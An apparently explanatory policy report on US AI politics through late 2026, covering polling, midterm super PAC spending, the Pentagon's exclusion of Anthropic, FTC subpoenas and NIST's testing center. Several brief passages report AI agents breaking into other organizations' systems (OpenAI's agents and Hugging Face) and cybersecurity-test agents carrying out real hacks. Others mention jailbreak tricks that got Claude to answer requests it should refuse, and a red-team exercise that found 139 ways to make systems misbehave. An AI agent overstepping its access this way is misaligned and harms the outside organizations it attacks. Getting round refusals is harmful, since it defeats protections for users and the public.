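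The other two polls were about the pace of AI development and people's feelings about AI. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers a June survey on whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life.

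| Poll | Reported by | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Vigers and Lall | Keep the rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Fort Worth Star-Telegram | Support a formal review before release | 76% | 64% |
| Annenberg, 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
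| Pew, June 2026 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |

The parties differ by 9 points on Gallup's question and 24 on Annenberg's. Party loyalty may partly explain why Annenberg's gap is larger, since a Republican who answers that the government has done too little is criticizing a Republican administration.

Republican support also holds across pollsters. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) of 1,000 likely Georgia voters found the same percentage among Republicans there. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first, compared with 83% of Democrats.

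These polls measure support for rules, which is not quite the same as support for research. Gallup combined safety with data security and did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so the 80% could include people who worry only about leaked medical records. Gallup also asked who should test AI systems before release, which bears more directly on research. In response, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% would make companies publish their safety test results. But 43% also thought that rules drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Many people evidently want the tests that Anthropic wants but share Sacks's suspicion of companies that write their own rules.

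The parties differ less over controlling AI than over other priorities. AP-NORC found similar shares of both parties in favor of keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. But Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems and eliminate many jobs, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. But 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of economic inequality, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

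Fox News found that six in ten Democrats favored coordinating with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. This difference matters a great deal for a slowdown, which needs other countries to join, but hardly at all for a safety test before release. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll from September in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They split over whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

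Mentioning China does not always turn Republicans against regulation. In March 2026 the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let China lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats, a gap that could be chance in a poll of that size. The next month Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found Republicans clearly more opposed to regulation than Democrats, although most voters preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead.

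The current party gap is also new. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and Republicans remained the more worried party through 2024. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have barely moved. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar split in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, in which the parties had viewed AI companies about equally in 2024. Changes in the technology seem unlikely to have reassured conservatives while alarming liberals. A Republican president who champions AI is a likelier cause, though neither survey tested that.

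So far neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% Republicans more, and 39% neither. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies. However, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published in September, gives Democrats a significant advantage.

### Republicans who want rules

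The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Republican voters are much less willing to override the states. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that only 20% of Republicans, and 16% of all voters, would bar states from regulating AI. The institute overstates this result by presenting it as a rejection of the industry's plan. Blocking state laws without replacing them is unpopular, but half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, so many might accept a national law that replaced the state ones.

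Some Republican politicians have broken with the investors too. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

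The most developed conservative case for rules comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. In America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*, it asks Congress to make developers publish:

- the values and behavior they train into their models
- their plans for managing safety risks
- their test methods and results, including red-teaming
- serious security incidents, including harms to children

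It also calls for legal protection for employees who report violations, and suggests paying them a share of any penalties. The proposal goes further than California's SB 53 as Amodei described it, because companies would have to publish their test results as well as their safety protocols.

The institute starts from the complaint about "woke AI", citing the Gemini images and a study in which 23 of 24 language models leaned left on political tests. Some of its evidence is thin. When someone suggested that OpenAI steer its model toward "better policies", Sam Altman, the chief executive, thanked him for the "feature request". The institute presents this exchange as proof of deliberate bias, but Altman's reply sounds like a joke. Its strongest example concerns a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to the family's lawsuit, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377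 of his messages for self-harm, and the company did nothing more with the information. The public learned this only because lawyers obtained it.

A disclosure law of this kind would let researchers of any politics use the published results to check the companies. But it might not cover the hiring chatbot that ranks Black-sounding names lower. The institute's list of required results includes ideological neutrality, child safety and "other forms of unacceptable harm", and officials could disagree about whether racial bias in hiring belongs in that last category.

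### Democrats who disagree about the companies

Democrats agree more on the need for AI rules than on what those rules should do. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has called for shutting down AI companies' dangerous models and pushing out the executives who approve them. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a milder law that requires transparency from large developers and protects workers who raise concerns. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who was backed by nearly $600,000 from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness".

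A second disagreement is over companies that ask for regulation. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the House progressives, wants to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", a group that would include some of Anthropic's backers. In a North Carolina primary in March, a committee of Public First, the pro-regulation network with ties to Anthropic, spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, count the race among the network's successes. Foushee co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI and wants federal technical standards, so the money helped a supporter of safety rules defeat a candidate from the party's left.

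Another pro-regulation group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to counter industry money. It spent more than $1 million to defeat Representative Jimmy Gomez, a sitting California Democrat, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted politicians to respond within days. His post on X, which raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models, had more than 150 million views when The Daily Wire, a conservative site, wrote about it. The site cited a count of 22 governors, senators and representatives who had responded to the post by calling for AI regulation. Nineteen were Democrats, and the three Republicans were Senator Ted Cruz and Representatives Anna Luna and Nathaniel Moran. This split is far more partisan than the one in the polls, but the count covers reactions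 to a viral post, not how anyone would vote on a bill.

The Daily Wire called Coxon's resignation "an op". Its writer pointed out that Coxon had spent at most five months at Anthropic, that officers of safety nonprofits reposted his message within 15 minutes, and that an early Anthropic investor had helped fund those groups. The writer also cited a report linking Coxon to a British group that runs influence campaigns. He concluded that Anthropic may have used Coxon to bring in regulation that would cripple its rivals.

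The quick reposts suggest that some people knew in advance, although Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with anyone. The reposts are poor evidence that Anthropic sent him. Coxon accused Anthropic by name of acting irresponsibly, and the writer acknowledged reports that Coxon's Anthropic stock would not vest. Coxon's short stay at Anthropic limits what he could know about the company, but he had worked at OpenAI for about three years before that. The writer wanted to discredit Coxon and the Democrats who welcomed him, but he agreed with part of Coxon's message and ended by arguing that AI companies should not operate without any controls.

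Trump was more dismissive. Axios reported that in mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. On that view, an evaluator's finding matters only if the president chooses to act on it. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) described him as heading for a fight with Congress and industry leaders. About two weeks later, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. In the AP-NORC poll from the same week, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

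### What the campaign money bought

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, with Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife among its largest donors. Public First followed months later to oppose it, led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Amodei was among Public First's donors, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit affiliate. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

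The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his loss was not a defeat for that position. It may still have sent a warning to other lawmakers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into silence on AI safety.

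The victory also hurt the network's fundraising. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a second $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

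NDTV Profit puts Public First's total above $63 million, by the group's own figures, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. Stan cites a lower combined figure of $79 million, probably because it covers only House and Senate seats. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48 candidates, and two races are still undecided. Its better record is weak evidence that its views are more popular, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats.

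The network took one large risk in the general election, when two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million trying to keep Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, in office. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to.

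Both may be right, but Graham's loss is weak evidence for either. Democrats took the Senate that night with gains in Kansas, Texas, Ohio and Iowa, according to Hindustan Times' *Ken Paxton to Mike Collins* (2026), and most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost. Exit polls did show broad unease about AI. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% in exit polling called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But much of the anger was about data centers. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and opponents in the Georgia poll mainly cited the environment, life near the sites, and water and electricity use. Voters can object to these things without having an opinion on whether anyone should test if chatbots can help make bioweapons.

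The new Congress will include more advocates of AI rules, but Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A Democratic majority would therefore need Republican votes, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. Leading the Future only needs to keep enough senators opposed, and it has just over $20 million left to spend.

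## What can the federal government do to a company that displeases it?

The executive branch can put pressure on an AI company without new legislation. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has bought AI models, investigated companies, sued states, and told military contractors which products to keep out of their work. Unlike the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026, these measures carry penalties.

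| Measure | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Penalty | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke AI" order and its guidance, 2025 | The president's control over agency purchasing | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their vendors | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model | Product behavior, and the test results a vendor hands over |
| State-law order, December 2025 | The president's power to direct agencies, which need existing law to act against a state | Federal agencies | For states, lawsuits and lost federal money | State rules on product behavior and disclosure |
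| Supply-chain-risk designation, March 2026 | Two laws on government contracting | The Pentagon and its contractors | Exclusion from military work | Terms of use |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation, 2026 | The federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Companies that receive subpoenas | Document demands and testimony, possibly a lawsuit | Safety incidents, safeguards and marketing |

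None of these measures forbids a company to study a harm, so any effect on research has to come indirectly.

### Buying only "unbiased" models

Trump turned the complaint about "woke AI" into purchasing policy on July 23, 2025, when he signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agency heads to buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if its developer followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

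Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", so a company that sells nothing to the government has no obligations under the order. A vendor accepts the order's principles as contract terms. If it breaks them and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

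The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, explained how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask which outputs the safety filters block, how the vendor tests for bias and with what results, and whether it changed the model to comply with any government other than the federal one, which would include a state government. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to rewrite their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirement on to its contracting staff in May. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Imposes Transparency Requirements on Contractors*).

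These rules are milder than the order's title suggests. Vendors can meet much of the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions and tests behind a model, and OMB left the words "such as DEI" out of its statement of the principle. OMB also exempted federal work on general testing standards, so the guidance does not apply to officials who develop methods for risk evaluation. It is also reasonable for agencies to want truthful models. According to Lawfare, agencies use language models to help deliver benefits and summarize reports, and the Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses one to help review plans for clinical trials.

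The order creates a problem for companies that find racial or sexual bias in their models. Suppose the company whose chatbot ranks Black-sounding names lower wants to sell it to an agency. The order counts "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" as a fault, so a contracting officer might welcome the test. But it also condemns "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the concept of unconscious bias, so the same officer might object to the fix. The agency can ask for the test results, while a company that never ran the test has none to hand over. The guidance also suggests comparing a model's answers to paired political questions, which might lead vendors to run tests they would otherwise skip. Its most likely effect on research is therefore to shift effort from discrimination to political slant.

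### Going after state laws

Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) on December 11, the same day OMB issued its guidance. The order targets states, but it also matters to companies that support state safety laws, such as Anthropic, and to researchers who use the information those laws require companies to publish.

Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most burdensome of these laws. States with laws on the list would lose some of the money left in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows, and other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override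 state ones. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law requiring AI models to alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices.

The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, so it could count as a disclosure law of this kind if officials read the First Amendment broadly. Trump did exclude child safety laws from the national legislation he asked his advisers to draft.

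An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who leads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument repeatedly. But Colorado changed its law before any court had settled the matter. Its 2024 AI act banned "algorithmic discrimination", and Trump had named it in his executive order as a law that might force models to produce false results. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state, and the Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that on April 27 the court, with the parties' agreement, stopped the state attorney general from enforcing the law until after a later ruling, but did not strike the law down.

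On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law that, according to EPIC, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". It still requires developers to tell business customers about a system's known limitations. On July 1, the FTC voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides statutes like Colorado's, even though the state had already repealed its statute, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Colorado dropped testing requirements while federal lawyers were attacking the law, but it is unclear how much they influenced the change, because xAI was also suing and businesses would have had to comply with the law.

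The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, could do more than the order. It would block states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan proposed in November that states be allowed to keep laws stronger than the federal one. Outside researchers depend on all three kinds of requirements for information that companies would not otherwise release.

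### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a machine chooses and kills targets without a person deciding, or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

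Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the later court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts, which would let the military use a model for anything the law permits. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the language. On February 26, Anthropic refused to give up either limit.

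Trump and Hegseth responded on social media on February 27. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* recounts that Trump told federal agencies to "CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity" with it. He also said that Anthropic would continue serving the department for up to six months, which fits poorly with the idea that its product was too dangerous to keep.

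On March 3, Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws. One, a military contracting law, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers sabotage, data theft or manipulation by "any person". On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

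The Pentagon says its concern is reliability. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, argued on CNBC in November that a supplier is a risk to the supply chain if the department and its contractors cannot use its product for their work. "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked. Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a wider list than the two limits the court described.

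Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department also presented evidence that researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer, and that Anthropic had called a potential operation a breach of its terms. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), writing that "operational uncertainty" arises when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

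This is a good argument for buying from another company but a weaker one for also punishing Anthropic, and OpenAI's contracts further weaken the case for punishment. In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon work allowed no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like the ones it rejected from Anthropic. The contracts may differ over who decides when a use violates these limits. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

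### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington because the two laws send challenges to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). In Washington, a federal appeals court declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

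Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and made the injunction permanent. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. She held that the designation under the military contracting law was invalid and was also unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

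The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk and that the act did not require it to show hostile intent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also excused the department for skipping steps that the act requires before a designation. By Steptoe's account, Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the act as requiring malicious intent.

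The judges also disagreed about motive. The majority in Washington found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, and that its public advocacy on AI safety played no part. But Lin was judging a wider set of measures, including Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors. A dispute over battlefield use can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why a company that makes truck parts for the Army should stop using Claude to write its advertisements. Both findings could be right if the contract started the quarrel and officials then went further than the contract required.

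The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no question important enough for the whole court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion from Pentagon work stands and Lin's injunction blocks the rest.

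### How a quarrel over uses could reach research

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change its terms of use and did not ask it to stop a study or withdraw a finding. The dispute still gives AI companies three reasons to be careful about what they study and publish.

A company's limits on how its AI is used can depend on research. According to Lin's summary, Anthropic holds that Claude is not yet safe enough for either of the two uses the company prohibits. A company can support such a claim only by testing, for example by counting how often a model mistakes a farmer for a soldier. If a company could lose its military business by acting on a bad result, its managers have less reason to order the test.

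The department also used Claude's refusal to answer questions as evidence against Anthropic, although the company later resolved the problem. Companies train models to refuse some requests, and safety researchers study how well this works. If a refusal can help justify excluding a supplier, companies have a reason to train models to refuse less, whatever the research recommends.

Opponents can also use a company's own warnings against it. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that a Trump-aligned think tank had urged the full court to deny the rehearing and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose. Lawyers at other AI companies may reasonably conclude that an opponent in court will quote a published warning. These are incentives, though, and the court rulings do not identify an effect on research,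 such as a canceled test or a softened paper.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By October 15 it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) first reported the subpoenas in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and the agency then confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

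The subpoenas cover records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and the inquiry centers on whether the companies took reasonable precautions against models that act without permission. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that, according to Axios's source, the agency plans to question top executives and later send demands to other AI companies.

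The inquiry therefore concerns safety failures. Reports by CBS News, Engadget and The News International mention only consumer protection. The FTC also enforces competition law, and it could plausibly have investigated cooperation between the companies because Amodei proposed in September that AI companies coordinate their pace.

This investigation is also harder to call political than the Pentagon's measures. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their agents broke into other organizations' systems, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over consumer protection the day before news of the subpoenas. However, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, and the FTC is trying to override state AI laws, though neither fact shows that the White House chose the targets.

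Of the four measures, this one affects risk evaluation most directly. In September, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up carrying out real hacks. The Hugging Face attack grew out of such a test. Liability would give companies a strong reason to seal off their testing environments, which is necessary to protect outsiders. It would also make them more reluctant to run the hardest tests or keep detailed notes on what went wrong. The FTC could reduce that reluctance by being more lenient with companies that promptly report incidents than with those that hide them.

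### Raising the price of refusal

Critics of the Pentagon's designation argue that it makes refusing Pentagon demands expensive, even though no law forbids refusing. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for turning down such demands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

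Contractors don't have to remove Claude unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But the Pentagon has asked them to certify that they do not use it, and National Law Review advises them to treat the designation as an active requirement. A cautious contractor may decide that dropping Claude everywhere is cheaper than proving that none of it touches military work, in which case Anthropic loses a customer that was never ordered to leave.

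Some of the measures, however, were bans. The Pentagon forbids the use of Claude in the work it covers, and the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models for almost three weeks in June. Hegseth's order to contractors would have barred Anthropic from doing business with a large part of American industry, but a judge blocked it.

Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it kept both limits and went to court. Investors had known about the exclusion for months when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in its first sale of shares to the public, the largest such sale ever. The stock closed that day 17% above the offer price. By the next morning, it had already dropped well below its first-day peak and was falling back toward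 the offer price when Michael called the company "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

OpenAI's behavior is also evidence that punishing Anthropic did not deter AI companies in general. OpenAI published its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance in July, four months after Hegseth punished Anthropic for insisting on similar ones.

Both companies are rich enough to lose a customer as large as the Pentagon. A startup that gets most of its revenue from military contractors could not afford that loss, so it would probably accept "any lawful use" before a dispute began. It would also have little reason to pay for a study of whether its model was ready for those uses.

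## What happened to the government's own AI testing center?

The federal government also tests AI models through a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. The Biden administration founded the office as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the fall of 2026. The center can test a model, sometimes before its public release, and publish the results with the government's authority, but it cannot stop a company from selling a product. Its staff work for the administration that their findings may embarrass, whereas Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court and sell to other customers.

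### The first tests

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, during the AI safety summit in Britain, and appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director the following February. According to an unofficial wiki entry, *US AI Safety Institute*, it started with a budget of $10 million, and more than 280 organizations had joined its research consortium by December 2024.

From the start, the center needed AI companies' consent to do its testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their major new models before and after release. The center and its British counterpart then tested both companies' models, publishing results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. They measured how well the models handled tasks in biology, cyberattack and software development. They also tried known tricks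 for getting Claude to answer requests it should refuse, and in most cases the tricks worked.

### Papers that NIST did not publish

In October 2024, AI researchers at a computer security conference in Virginia spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model. Wired's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025) reports that the researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. They also found shortcomings in the NIST guidance they were using to classify the failures. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of Biden's term but did not publish it. Wired's anonymous sources said it was one of several AI papers NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming administration.

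This is a chilling effect in the strict sense, because Trump's officials were not yet in office and could not have ordered it. It is also one of the few cases where the effect on research is visible, because researchers wrote up their work and then could not share it. The evidence for the motive is weaker, since it comes from people Wired did not name, and agencies often leave work unfinished when a president's term ends. But NIST had finished this report, and any company that uses NIST's guidance would have benefited from knowing where it falls short.

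### What the 2025 research agreement dropped

Kelly left in February 2025, the month of the planned mass firings. The firings are weak evidence of hostility to AI testing, because they would have hit any new office hard.

The agreement that NIST sent to members of the research consortium in early March is much better evidence. Wired's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’ From Powerful Models* (2025) compared it with the earlier version, which had encouraged members to help find and fix models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and dropped work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing the origin of content. It now told members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

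NIST had good reason to care about political slant, since Brookings and others have found that chatbots lean left. But it could have added that subject without dropping the others. Dropping the work on AI-generated content is particularly hard to explain as a correction of bias, because a tool that identifies faked videos is equally useful to both parties.

The agreement restricted which questions members could study, but only in work done through the consortium. A member could still use its own money to study why a hiring chatbot ranks Black-sounding names lower. That study would have fit a subject NIST had asked for under the old agreement, but under the new one the researcher would have to present the ranking as a form of ideological bias or do the work outside the consortium.

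### A new name and new duties

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on June 3, 2025. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. Companies gave it access to their models voluntarily, and its guidelines were only advice.

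The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on dangerous capabilities. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now directs it toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and lists no duty to study discrimination, misinformation or other effects of AI products on the public.

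Which risks the center covers depends largely on how officials read the word "demonstrable". In 2025 it could have excluded the loss of human control over an AI system, which was then mostly a forecast. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it became hard to call that risk hypothetical. The center has since published a paper on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, so it has worked on at least part of the problem.

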